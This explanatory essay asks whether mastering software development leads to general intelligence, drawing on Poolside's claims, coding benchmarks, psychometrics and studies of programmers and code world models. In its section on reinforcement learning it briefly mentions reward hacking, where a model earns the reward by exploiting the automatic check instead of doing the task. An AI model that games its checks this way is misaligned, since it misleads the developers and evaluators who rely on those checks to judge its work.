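# Is software development a good proxy for general intelligence?

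## What is being claimed when software is called a proxy for general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that does well across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. No agreed test for it exists, so researchers and companies use proxies, which are easier to measure or train on. Software development is a popular proxy. It includes deciding on, designing, writing, testing and maintaining programs, while coding is only the writing. A few companies have gone further and built their business on the view that an AI able to master software would already have most of the components of general intelligence.

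Poolside, an American company that Jason Warner and Eiso Kant founded in 2023, holds this view most explicitly. In *Poolside's journey to AGI*, Warner and Kant call mastering software development "the fastest path to AGI". They are thinking of long jobs with many steps, and argue that anyone who builds a large software system needs "an understanding and model of the world" and must reason, plan and weigh alternatives. They say thinking, reasoning and planning make up "base intelligence", so an AI that acquires these abilities through software can use them elsewhere.

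On a second company page also titled *poolside's journey to AGI*, Wang, Zinov and colleagues explicitly use the phrase "a proxy for general intelligence" and add a practical reason for focusing on software. Software demands broad knowledge and deep planning, yet every experiment runs on a computer, which shows at once whether an attempt worked. They expect sight and movement to come fairly easily to a system that already reasons in language. The practical reason is about convenience and would hold even if software drew on only a small part of intelligence.

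Warner and Kant attach a three-step plan to the argument: help developers build software, then let anyone build software by directing an AI, then extend the abilities "beyond software to all other fields". Poolside makes its money at the first step by selling coding models, so it has an interest in people believing that the first step leads to the third. Kant also gave a commercial reason for the order in an interview with the World Economic Forum, predicting that software would be the first major economically valuable ability in which AI closes the gap with people.

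### What Poolside has done in 2026, and who else holds the view

Poolside's public record so far concerns step one almost entirely. Its first publicly available models came out in April 2026, and *Introducing Laguna XS.2 and Laguna M.1* (Kant and Warner, 2026) presented them as models for coding and long jobs. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) restates the founding belief that mastery of coding by agents is the key to solving "all knowledge tasks", because code is the most general medium for expressing and checking solutions to "structured problems". That reason does not cover all knowledge tasks, since plenty of knowledge work, such as deciding whom to hire, does not arrive as a structured problem.

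A stronger model, Laguna S 2.1, followed in July. According to Poolside's *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026), it solved 70.2% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work done through typed commands, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 88.8%. The company conceded that the model was "not yet at the frontier", as The Next Web's *Poolside releases Laguna S 2.1, the open-weight coding model* reported. In Poolside's own figures, Laguna S 2.1 beat the much bigger DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max on all five coding tests for which the company gave both scores, once by 40.4% to 9.0%, but lost by 49.7% to 55.9% on Toolathlon, which tests agents on tasks across many kinds of application. A single pair of models of very different sizes can't settle whether coding is a good proxy for general intelligence, but in this case the lead in coding did not extend to a broader test.

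Kant repeated the argument that month in a Latent Space podcast interview, *Inside the Model Factory*, saying that work on long software tasks leads towards AGI "because it forces us to solve the hard problems". As evidence that the skills carry over, Kant said the new model was good at research tasks that Poolside had never trained it for, and had done well in first runs of a legal benchmark. Poolside had not checked the legal result thoroughly enough to publish it, and Kant said the company was not yet trying to give the model first-rate medical or legal knowledge.

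In August 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion to license Poolside's model-building software, offer jobs to 109 of its staff and invest $1 billion in the remaining company, Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*. The founders stayed, and in a letter to investors quoted by Latent Space, they attributed the deal to Poolside's failure to raise $2 billion in time to pay for a cluster of 40,000 advanced chips. So the deal is not evidence that the argument about software was wrong.

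The letter narrows the argument. It divides valuable problems into those that are "intelligence bound", such as building software, accounting and proving theorems, and those that are "experiment bound", such as curing cancer, where no amount of intelligence can make progress without real-world results. The founders now expect most of AI's value to come from experiment-bound problems. They also wrote that they were not ready to share their updated vision, so it is unclear whether the three-step plan still stands.

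Reflection AI's *A Path to Superintelligence* (2025) similarly claims that "solving autonomous coding will enable superintelligence more broadly". The company planned first to build a superhuman coding system, then to use it as the blueprint for all other work done on computers. This second step is shorter than Poolside's third because Reflection AI defines superintelligence as a system that does most cognitive work on a computer. That definition excludes physical work such as surgery and plumbing.

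### How coding agents work, and how developers test and train them

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn one into a coding agent, developers run it in a loop inside a program called a harness. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and feeds the result back as text, and the model writes the next command. A harness can have very few tools. Kant told Latent Space that Poolside's has about six, for things like running commands, writing files and fetching web pages.

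In a November 2025 conference demonstration recorded in AI Engineer's *AGI* (2025), Warner and Kant gave such an agent a database program written in Ada, an old programming language. The agent read the project and explained what the program did. Kant asked it to convert the program to Rust, a newer language, and it wrote about 1,150 lines, ran the commands to build the program and produced a summary. Kant then started the program, created a table of users, added a record and retrieved it. The up arrow did not recall earlier commands, so Kant asked for that feature. The agent found a suitable library, edited the files, rebuilt the program and wrote a small script to test the feature, which worked. AI Engineer notes that a few successful queries do not show that the Rust version behaves exactly like the Ada one.

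Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For *SWE-bench*, probably the best-known coding benchmark, Jimenez and colleagues (2023) collected 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects. Each task starts from a real report of a fault or a missing feature. The model receives the report and the project's code, and must find and change the relevant parts, which may be in several files. A program then runs tests on the edited project, and the task counts as solved if they pass (*Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver*, 2024). No person judges whether the repair is elegant or whether the feature was a good idea. In 2023 the best model solved 1.96% of the tasks.

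The same kind of automatic check can drive training. Developers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, and it has four steps:

1. Task. The developer prepares a sealed-off copy of a software project, a written request, and tests that a correct solution would pass.
2. Attempt. The model works on the request as an agent, usually several times over. Chance plays a part in what it writes, so the attempts differ.
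3. Automatic check. A program runs the tests and gives each attempt a reward, for instance 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
4. Update. The training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the choices in successful attempts become more probable and those in failed ones less so.

A common version of the update subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. If two attempts out of eight pass, the average is 0.25, so a pass counts as +0.75 and a failure as −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. Training therefore needs a large supply of tasks that the model passes only some of the time. Wang and colleagues say Poolside runs millions of coding environments to provide them. In AI Engineer's *RL for Autonomous Coding* (2025), Aakanksha Chowdhery of Reflection AI likewise says coding is attractive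 because executing the code provides feedback.

RLVR improves coding. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a mid-sized open model inside three harnesses and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of the benchmark. Its score rose from 64.0% to 70.4% in one harness, from 62.4% to 68.2% in another and from 57.2% to 66.6% in the third. The same model's starting scores differed by almost seven points across harnesses, so a coding score measures a model together with its harness. Du and colleagues also warn that the signal is corrupted by crashes and by reward hacking, where a model gets the reward by exploiting the check instead of doing the task. These results cover only coding, so they don't show whether the trained model improved at anything else.

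### Four claims inside one phrase

People who call software a proxy for general intelligence may mean any of four things, and they often switch between them without noticing.

The *measurement* claim is that coding scores indicate how able a model is in general. Jimenez and colleagues come close to making it when they write that advances on their benchmark are steps towards models that are "more practical, intelligent, and autonomous". This claim could be true even if the rest of the argument were false. If every developer improved its models each year by training them on more text of every kind, coding scores would rise together with scores in law and medicine and would predict them well, much as children's shoe sizes predict how well they read. Practice on code would not have caused the other gains. A narrow specialist might be able to master software, and coding scores would still indicate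 general ability as long as nobody had built one. The best coding model might also be unable to build a better AI.

The *training* claim is that practice on code produces general ability, as in Kant's remark about research tasks. Two models could have the same coding score even if one had a broad education and then improved at legal reasoning by practising on code, while the other could only code. Practice on code would have produced wider ability in the first model, but the score would not distinguish it from the second. The second model would also show that software development does not require general ability, and neither model would necessarily be able to build a successor.

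Warner and Kant's sentence about needing a model of the world makes a third claim, about demand: neither a person nor a machine can master software without general ability. Software could require that ability without teaching it, just as conference interpreting requires two languages, though sitting in the booth won't teach someone the second. The complete job might require an understanding of people and organizations that a model has to get from somewhere other than code, and that tests built from small repairs don't measure at all. Even a machine with all of that understanding might lack the data or equipment to create anything more capable.

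The last claim, the *instrument* claim, is that an AI that masters software can build systems with the other abilities, since AI systems are software. A program that wrote excellent machine-learning code but was hopeless at everything else might produce a separate system that practised medicine. The program's coding scores would not measure its own breadth, its training would not have made it general, and mastering software would not have required it to be general. A modest form of this is already routine. Poolside's technical report describes agents that design and run experiments for the company's next models, and Kant expects agents to write their own small scripts instead of choosing from dozens of ready-made tools.

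Poolside argues from a claim about demand, that nobody can master software without general ability, to a claim about training. If the demand claim is true, and practice on code is enough to reach mastery, then practice on code must produce general ability. The argument is valid, but its soundness depends almost entirely on whether practice on code is enough. A model may improve for years and then stall because it lacks something it can't learn from code. If the demand claim is false, a model may master software through practice without gaining general ability. The demand claim also gives less support to measurement than it seems to. It implies that a model with complete mastery of software would have general ability, but not that a model that solves 70% of a benchmark has 70% of that ability.

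### Which general intelligence?

How much evidence each claim requires depends on what "general intelligence" means, and there are at least three serious answers.

The simplest definition of general intelligence is breadth of performance, meaning that a system does many different things well. This is close to how companies talk. Warner and Kant look forward to machines doing "most economically valuable work", and one recent definition of AGI is based on scores in ten separate domains. The difficulty is deciding what level of performance is enough. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of definitions, warns that those based on performance can be so loose that existing systems trivially pass.

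In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account its built-in knowledge (priors), how much practice it has had (experience), and how far the tasks differ from what it has encountered before (generalization difficulty). By this definition, if two systems have the same score, the one that needed less built-in knowledge and less practice is more intelligent. Chollet treats skill as only the output of intelligence and rejects performance as the measure, because with unlimited practice a developer can make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks even if it can barely generalize.

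*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet in dialogue form, grants that learning efficiently is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* objects to ARC-AGI, the series of puzzles Chollet built to apply his definition, because it may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. The puzzles are meant to be easy for people and hard to solve by memory, but they have become much easier for AI models. In August 2026 Latent Space relayed a score of 84.6% on the second edition for Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 25 cents a task. By Chollet's own standard, that score is hard to interpret without knowing how much the model had trained on similar puzzles.

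The third answer comes from psychometrics, the science of mental measurement. People who do better than average on one kind of mental test tend to do better on others too, and a single statistical dimension, the general factor or *g*, accounts for much of the variation. In its simplest form the model treats a person's score on a test as the sum of two parts:

score = (the test's loading) × (the person's *g*) + (a part specific to that test)

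A test's loading measures how closely its scores track the common factor. The higher the loading, the better the test works as a proxy for the other tests, and the less its scores reflect what is specific to that test. The factor describes differences within a population, so a loading found among people may not hold among AI models. Researchers have to compute it separately for AI, using many models' scores on many tests.

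The measurement claim depends on this third notion, or something like it, because it holds only if coding loads heavily on whatever AI models' abilities have in common. Chollet's definition fits the claim worst, because developers train their models on enormous quantities of code, and skill that comes after so much practice is weak evidence of efficient learning.

The training claim requires only the notion of intelligence as breadth. A developer would have to show that practice on code improves a model's work in other fields. A stronger version, that practice on code lets a model learn an unfamiliar skill from fewer examples than before, requires Chollet's notion of intelligence.

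The demand claim looks implausible if general intelligence means breadth, since excellent programmers are often incompetent at law or nursing. It is far more attractive on Chollet's definition, because developers on a large software project repeatedly have to learn unfamiliar systems quickly. The instrument claim requires only breadth, and only in the system that the AI builds, so the AI doing the building can be narrow.

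Poolside's founders draw on more than one of these notions. They state their goal as breadth, but their argument concerns "base intelligence", a common core of thinking and planning that resembles the general factor more than a list of occupations. Air Street Press reported the same idea from a 2025 talk by Kant, which described the ability to plan, understand and reason as "universal". For this core to lead to breadth, Poolside must also assume that once a system can reason and plan, closing the remaining gaps between fields is mostly a matter of adding data. Kant came close to saying this to Latent Space when he described medicine and law as areas where the company could later supply more data. Doctors and lawyers may well disagree about how much of their work added data would cover.

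## Which mental abilities does building software use?

Warner and Kant consider thinking, reasoning and planning the core abilities that building software requires. An ordinary task suggests that it uses others too. Suppose a company sells a calendar program that lets people book single meetings, and customers in several countries ask for meetings that repeat every week.

### One job from request to release

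The request is a single line. The developer first reads the program and finds that it stores each meeting as a moment in universal time, the worldwide reference that is unaffected by local clock changes. The obvious way to repeat a meeting weekly is to keep adding seven times 24 hours to that moment.

A programmer can work out by reasoning how a program that schedules a weekly meeting across time zones might go wrong. Suppose a meeting is held on Mondays at 9:00 in New York and 14:00 in London. In 2026, American clocks went forward on March 8 and British clocks on March 29. If the program added 168 hours each week, the meeting would move to 10:00 in New York from March 9. If it kept the meeting at 9:00 in New York, people in London would have to join at 13:00 for three Mondays before returning to 14:00.

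To decide which of these is right, the developer has to know how offices use calendars, or ask someone who does, because reasoning about the code isn't enough. The developer also has to realize that the customer who wrote the request probably never thought about March. Someone else has usually decided by now whether the feature is worth building at all.

Suppose the company decides that meeting times follow the organizer's time zone. The program must store a rule, such as "Mondays at 9:00, New York time", and calculate the exact moment of each meeting from it. This takes planning, because the reminders, the room bookings and the phone app are all built to use exact moments. The developer first changes those parts to accept either form, then converts the stored meetings, and only then lets customers create repeating ones. Doing these steps in the wrong order would cause people to miss meetings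 during the change.

Developers of calendar software need to know about scheduling throughout their work. On the night the clocks go forward, 2:30 in the morning does not exist in New York. A monthly meeting on the 31st has no date in June. Governments change their clock rules, so a meeting booked for next year may have to move. If someone has shifted one Monday's meeting to Tuesday and the organizer then moves the whole series to the afternoon, the developer has to decide whether the shifted meeting should move too. The developer has to keep all these cases in mind while editing a file that concerns only one of them. Remembering why a colleague gave reminders their own list two years ago also helps.

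The developer then writes tests for the awkward dates, has a colleague review the changes, adds a note to the help pages and releases the changes to a few customers. The following March one of them, in Phoenix, complains that the weekly call with New York has moved by an hour. The program is right, because New York changes its clocks and Phoenix doesn't. The developer has to work that out, explain it politely and consider whether the screen should show both cities' times.

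### Where the difficulty and the time go

Very little of the difficulty in this job came from the programming language. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) divided the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. Essential difficulties lie in working out a complicated set of interlocking concepts, such as whose clock a meeting follows. Accidental difficulties lie in expressing those concepts in a programming language and getting them to run on a machine, which includes remembering how to write a date in a particular language. Brooks thought the hardest single part of the work was "deciding precisely what to build", because clients usually don't know what they want until they have tried a version of it.

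If accidental work takes up a share *a* of the total effort, a tool that removes all of it speeds up the job by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*). A tenfold gain would require *a* to be at least 0.9, but Brooks believed that the conceptual work already took most of the time. On this view, turning a finished design into correct code is only the easier part of the job. Machines may still be able to do the harder part. Brooks expected little from AI, but he had in mind the expert systems of the 1980s, which applied rules collected from specialists. A present-day language model can propose a design or point out the problem with March.

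In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) went further than Brooks and argued that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' heads. Programmers who have this theory can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world and why it is built as it is. They can also see how a new demand resembles something the program already does.

Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a machine. A second group of programmers wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. They had the full program, long notes on its design and personal advice from the group that wrote it. In several major cases they still proposed additions that would have wrecked the design, even though the notes discussed at length the facilities that made such additions unnecessary. The original group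 spotted the problem at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without that advice. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless. A newcomer to the calendar team could do similar damage by trying to fix the Phoenix complaint with a return to universal time.

Two cases are little evidence for Naur's broad conclusion that nobody can rebuild a program's theory from its documentation alone. One is the compiler, and the other is a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories. That system's long-standing programmers easily solved problems that defeated the programmers at particular sites, who had the documentation and full guidance from the producer's staff. The agent in Warner and Kant's demonstration explained an unfamiliar Ada program after reading its files, though explaining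 what a program does is easier than knowing why its programmers rejected the alternatives. Still, Naur's cases are good evidence that people who maintain software rely on long memory and on familiarity with the part of the world the program serves, which is close to what Warner and Kant mean by a model of the world.

Surveys of working hours also suggest that writing code is a small part of the job. *Today was a Good Day* (Meyer, Barr and colleagues) analysed 5,971 responses from Microsoft developers and found that they spend little of their time on development. *The Daily Life of Software Engineers during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Russo, Hanel and colleagues, 2021) reproduces the breakdown for a typical day: 17% coding, 15% meetings, 14% fixing bugs and 10% email. The 192 engineers in its own sample, who were working from home for many different companies in April 2020, reported spending 18%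 of their time coding. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 and found that coding took about 11% of their week, and communication and meetings about 12%. By Brooks's arithmetic, a tool that wrote all their new code instantly would let them do only about 12% more work in the same time.

These numbers are rough because developers estimated their own hours, only 8% of those whom Kumar and colleagues invited gave complete answers, and a security drive at Microsoft may have distorted the weeks in question. The definition of coding makes an even bigger difference. Meyer and colleagues recorded that work on code took up 44% of a typical day if bug fixing, testing and code review count. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a figure of more than 60% for coding in a broad sense that includes debugging and tidying up existing code. The rest of the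 day contributes too. Meyer and colleagues found that meetings were unproductive only in the phases when developers were writing software, and were constructive during planning, specification and release, as the calendar job would suggest.

### The job set against ten cognitive domains

Comparing software development with general intelligence requires a list of the abilities that general intelligence includes. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the range and level of a well-educated adult's mental abilities. It bases its list on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed by analysing which test scores rise and fall together. It leaves out bodily abilities such as touch and movement and lists ten domains, each worth 10 points, so a score of 100 means AGI.

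A person scores each model by hand, trying tasks that Hendrycks and colleagues describe with examples and judging whether the model can do them. Each domain's 10 points are split among narrower abilities. For example, on-the-spot reasoning has 4 points for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for theory of mind (working out what other people know and think), 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation (inferring an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong"). Planning, which is prominent in Poolside's argument, is worth 1 point out of 100 overall. GPT-5 got 7 of the 10 points for on-the-spot reasoning, losing 2 on induction and 1 on adaptation.

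The table below gives the scores of two OpenAI models and rates how much the calendar job uses each domain. The ratings are judgements about this one job, and building a video game would use far more vision and mathematics.

| Domain | Use in the calendar job | Where it comes in | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Light | How offices and clocks work; almost no science or history | 8 | 9 |
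| Reading and writing | Heavy | Requests, design notes, reviews, help pages | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Light | Arithmetic with dates | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Heavy | Finding the March problem, ordering the changes, guessing what customers assume | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Heavy, for text | Keeping the awkward cases in mind while editing | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Heavy | Learning the program and the reasons behind its design | 0 | 0 |
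| Long-term memory retrieval | Heavy | Recalling tools and alternative designs without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Light | Checking the calendar on screen | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Not at all | Colleagues can hold every discussion in writing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Light | Fast reading and writing help; reaction time doesn't | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | | 27 | 57 |

Software development relies heavily on five of the ten domains. GPT-5 earned 25 of the 50 points in those five and 32 of the 50 in the others. It was, if anything, weaker in the abilities that software development uses most, mainly because it scored zero for storing new memories.

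Programmers still used such models. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a model's context window, the text it can take into account at one time, can be big enough to hold a whole software project, so the model can reread the project each time instead of remembering it. They call workarounds like this "capability contortions" and argue that this one would break down on work that builds up context over days or weeks. Even with that limit, the workaround lets an AI do a job without the ability a person would use for it.

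Software also fits the ten domains more loosely than a single rating per row suggests. Only 2 of the 10 points for working memory concern text, and the rest involve sounds, images or combinations of them, which the calendar job hardly needs. Knowing how databases handle dates earns no points, because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude specialized, economically valuable know-how. Someone might therefore score 100 points without being able to program, and a brilliant software engineer could fall well short of that score.

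*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* objects that the evaluator can choose the weights, the rule for adding up the scores and the conditions for testing memory, all of which affect the totals. The memory conditions matter a good deal for coding agents, many of which can write notes to a file and read them later. An evaluator could count that as long-term memory or as a way to compensate for lacking it. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable, and advise people to report the ten scores along with the total.

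Both sets of scores are now out of date, since OpenAI has replaced both models. However, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still takes its frontier model's scores from the 2025 table.

### What studies of human programmers found

Good programmers could tend to have high general ability even if programming doesn't make people generally abler. This could happen if able people learn to program faster, or if less able people give up. *Computer programmers show distinct, expertise-dependent brain responses to violations* cites statistics suggesting that as many as half of the students who enrol in introductory programming courses drop out.

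*Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages* (Prat, Madhyastha and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of what predicts success among beginners. The researchers measured the abilities of young adults who had never programmed, then gave them ten 45-minute sessions of online Python lessons. Among the 36 learners in the analysis, fluid reasoning, measured with abstract pattern puzzles, correlated at 0.71 with the quality of a rock-paper-scissors program they wrote afterwards (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation), 0.66 with learning speed and 0.55 with scores on a Python knowledge test. The corresponding correlations were 0.54, 0.56 and 0.45 for foreign-language aptitude, and 0.54, 0.52 and 0.42 for numeracy.

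Prat and colleagues then analyzed how much of the variation between learners each measure explained when the measures were combined. On average, reasoning and working memory accounted for 34%, language aptitude for 17%, electrical activity in the resting brain for 10% and numeracy for 2%. The numeracy figure is easy to misread because the method assigns any overlap between measures to whichever one enters first. On its own, numeracy would account for about 29% of the variation in program quality (0.54 squared), but most of that overlaps with the other measures. The sample was also small, and the learners had only seven and a half hours of lessons, which is very different from a task like redesigning a calendar.

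A much larger study, of 1,251 Spanish pupils, points in the same direction. Computational thinking, by which the testers meant roughly programming skill, correlated at 0.44 with reasoning and 0.67 with problem solving (cited in Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros, 2018, *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming*).

Brain scans offer a possible explanation. *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* (Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues, 2020) reports scans of 24 people who knew Python and 19 who knew ScratchJr, a picture-based programming language for young children. The volunteers predicted what short programs would do and solved matching problems written in ordinary sentences. Comparing the two tasks separates reading code from thinking about the problem the code describes.

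The multiple demand system, a brain network also active during logic, mathematics and memory tasks, responded more strongly to code than to sentences, by an estimated 1.03 for Python and 1.38 for ScratchJr on the study's response scale. The language system responded more weakly to code than to sentences, by 0.98 and 0.99 respectively. No region of the multiple demand system specialized in code. *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, a study of 15 programmers with at least five years' experience, also found that code engaged a general executive network distinct from the language areas. The brain activity for code overlapped most with the activity for formal logic.

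Language aptitude helps people learn Python, yet the brain's language areas do little once they can read it. The aptitude test may measure a general knack for learning systems of rules, or language may matter more to beginners. Overlapping brain activity doesn't prove that two tasks use the same mental operations, and predicting the output of a short program is only one part of a developer's work.

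To test whether learning to program makes people more capable, researchers have to teach some people to program and compare them with others. Scherer and colleagues combined 539 measured effects from 105 studies. Programming lessons raised programming skills by 0.75 standard deviations and other skills by 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.59). A gain of 0.47 would move an average pupil to about the 68th percentile of the comparison group. Creative thinking, mathematics and metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking) improved most, while literacy and school achievement improved least.

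The true effect is probably smaller. Gains were significantly larger in studies where the comparison group had no alternative lessons, so some of the benefit may come from extra attention or novelty. Published studies also reported larger effects than unpublished ones. Results for particular skills are inconsistent. A meta-analysis from 2000 found an effect of −0.13 on creative thinking, one of the skills that gained most in the later work. In neighbouring fields such as chess, music and working-memory training, reviewers have found little evidence that skills carry over to dissimilar tasks. Some benefit to pupils seems likely, but these studies covered courses for learners and didn't test whether a professional developer becomes more capable in general after another thousand hours of programming.

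### Why the human pattern may not hold for machines

Prat and colleagues gave all their learners the same amount of practice, so those who did well were those who learned quickly. AI developers, by contrast, give their models far more practice at some skills than at others, and practice on code can raise the part of a score that is specific to coding without raising the general part.

The human correlations may also depend on how brains are built. If code, logic and mathematics all use one executive network, a person in whom that network works well will tend to be good at all three. Language models don't inherit such a network, and they combine strengths and weaknesses differently from people. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics, including calculus, but none for remembering what someone told it the day before, a combination that would suggest brain damage in a person.

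An employer who watches a job candidate design the calendar feature well can reasonably infer that the candidate has many other abilities, such as remembering next week what the team decided today. Interviewers don't test for that because these abilities occur together in people. The same performance by an AI agent justifies far fewer inferences, so an employer who wants to know whether the agent will remember has to test it.

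## Does writing software require a model of the world?

In AI research, a world model is an internal representation of how a system behaves that lets its holder predict what an action will do. (*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) uses the term differently, for a Python program that an agent writes to record its current guess about how an unfamiliar game works.) Warner and Kant say that anyone who builds a large software system needs a world model. But "world" can mean any system, however small, and programmers deal with at least two: the machine that runs the program and the part of the outside world that the program is for, such as a payroll office, a road network or a hospital ward. An agent could predict the machine very well while knowing almost nothing about payroll.

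### A payroll program that runs correctly and pays the wrong amount

This Python program works out an employee's overtime for one week:

```
hours = [12, 7, 7, 7, 7]
total = 0
for h in hours:
    total = total + h
overtime = max(0, total - 40)
```

The first line stores the hours worked from Monday to Friday, and the second sets a running total to 0. The next two lines add each day's hours in turn, so the total becomes 12, then 19, 26, 33 and 40. The last line subtracts 40 and takes the result or 0, whichever is larger, so overtime is 0. Someone who can follow these steps without running the program has a model of the machine, at least for these five lines. They can use the same model to predict the effect of a change, such as that overtime would be 2 if Friday's 7 were a 9.

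Now suppose the employee works in California. State law generally requires overtime pay for work beyond eight hours in a day as well as beyond 40 in a week, so the employee earns four hours of overtime on Monday alone, and the program pays none. Tracing the program again won't reveal the bug, because every line does what its author intended. A test would also pass if its author believed that only the weekly total counted. To find the bug, a developer has to know the law or think to look it up. A language model may well have learned the law, but probably from text about employment law rather than from code.

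### What a language model can learn from programs alone

A model trained on code might learn what programs look like without learning what they do. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, tested this by training a small language model from scratch on programs that control Karel, a simulated robot that moves around an 8-by-8 grid and picks up or puts down markers. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained five pairs of grids, followed by a program of six to ten commands that turned the first grid in each pair into the second. The training text never included the grids in between. By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new examples.

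Jin and Rinard then trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. As the model wrote each command, the probes predicted the robot's position at that point in the program, the direction it faced and whether an obstacle was in front of it. The strongest probe scored 82.3% on a combined measure of the three. In the second half of training, the probes' scores and the model's ability to write correct programs rose closely together.

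However, the network might store only a list of the commands so far, and the probe might learn Karel's rules itself and use them to work out the robot's position. As a control, Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the commands, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward, for instance. They recalculated where the robot would have gone and trained new probes to find those positions in the same internal activity. If the network stored only a list, the new meanings should have been as easy to learn as the old ones, but the strongest probe's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 76.1% and a simpler probe's fell from 79.1% to 66.7%.

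This is good evidence that the network represented something about the robot's actual situation. It is also a reason to be cautious about probes, since one still scored 76.1% for a set of rules the network had never encountered. Jin and Rinard used only programs without loops or branches, so their result may not apply even to the payroll program.

### Predicting what a program will do

A more direct test is to show a model a program and ask for its output. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière et al., 2024) does this with 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. GPT-4, the best model at the time, predicted 81% of the outputs when it reasoned step by step. In the reverse task, it found an input that produced a given output 75% of the time. *Codoku* (2026) reports that the language model GLM 5.2 has since solved all 1,600 tasks, two per function, when working as an agent. An agent can run the functions, so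 the perfect score is not evidence that the model predicted anything.

In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) removed the tools and used harder programs, mostly solutions to programming contest problems. Each of the 400 cases had one input that led to a short run and another that led to a longer one. In one case, the loop runs five times for the first input and 1,002 times for the second, and the correct answer for the second is 251,502. The researchers also asked for the values of certain variables partway through the longer run.

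GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning, the strongest of the seven model settings, correctly predicted 93.0% of the outputs for short runs and 77.0% for long ones. It gave the right values 65.5% of the time inside the loop and 63.5% just after it. With minimal reasoning, the same model scored 46.2% on short runs, 32.9% on long ones and 7.8% inside the loop. The difference suggests that the model gets most of its answers by working through the program in writing.

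Chen and colleagues warn that the longer inputs also changed the values and the paths through the program, so length alone may not explain the drop. The hardest cases came from a routine in a widely used library for analysing networks. On these, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 6 of 120 questions and none of the 60 about variables. Few programmers would do better by hand, and almost all would run the program instead.

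### Does practice at prediction make a better programmer?

If software work depends on predicting what code will do, training a model to predict this should make it better at the work. Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team tried this with Code World Model, described in *CWM* (2025). The team ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded the values of the local variables after each line. During training, the model is given the source code and a starting point, and predicts which line runs next and what the variables contain afterwards. In the payroll program, for example, it would have to predict that adding Tuesday's hours changes the total from 12 to 19.

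The team also used 3 million records of agents working on real software projects. From these the model learned to predict both the agents' commands and the computer's replies. To find out what each kind of data contributed, the team trained smaller versions of the model on different mixtures:

| Training data | Output prediction on CRUXEval | Tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| General data and past changes to software projects | 44.6% | 18.6% |
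| The same, plus records of running functions | 73.9% | 18.4% |
| The same, plus records of agents at work | 74.5% | 22.1% |

Training on the records of running functions made the model much better at predicting output but no better at repairing software. One likely reason is that an agent can run the code, so it gains little from predicting the result. Another is that the hard part of a repair may be something else, such as finding the right file. Training on the agents' records did help with repairs, but those records show how an agent behaves as well as how a computer responds, so the model may have gained more from imitation than from a better world model. The models were small and had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, and larger ones might behave differently. Still, the table is evidence against the idea that a better line-by-line model of the machine makes a better software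 engineer.

The full-sized model predicted 94.3% of CRUXEval's outputs correctly when it reasoned in ordinary language. When Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, had it predict each program's execution line by line instead, it got 85.0% right, and its mistakes involved text far more often than numbers or lists. On chains of five operations, the model was always right about numbers, lists and sets, but right only 25% of the time about text. Rahmani attributes the errors with text to how language models read it, in chunks of several characters whose boundaries shift when the text changes.

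Long programs caused a different problem. The model usually predicted a command's effect correctly but wrote down the wrong command as the next one to run, which made the later steps wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct commands, the model still tracked the variables with 90% accuracy after 128 steps.

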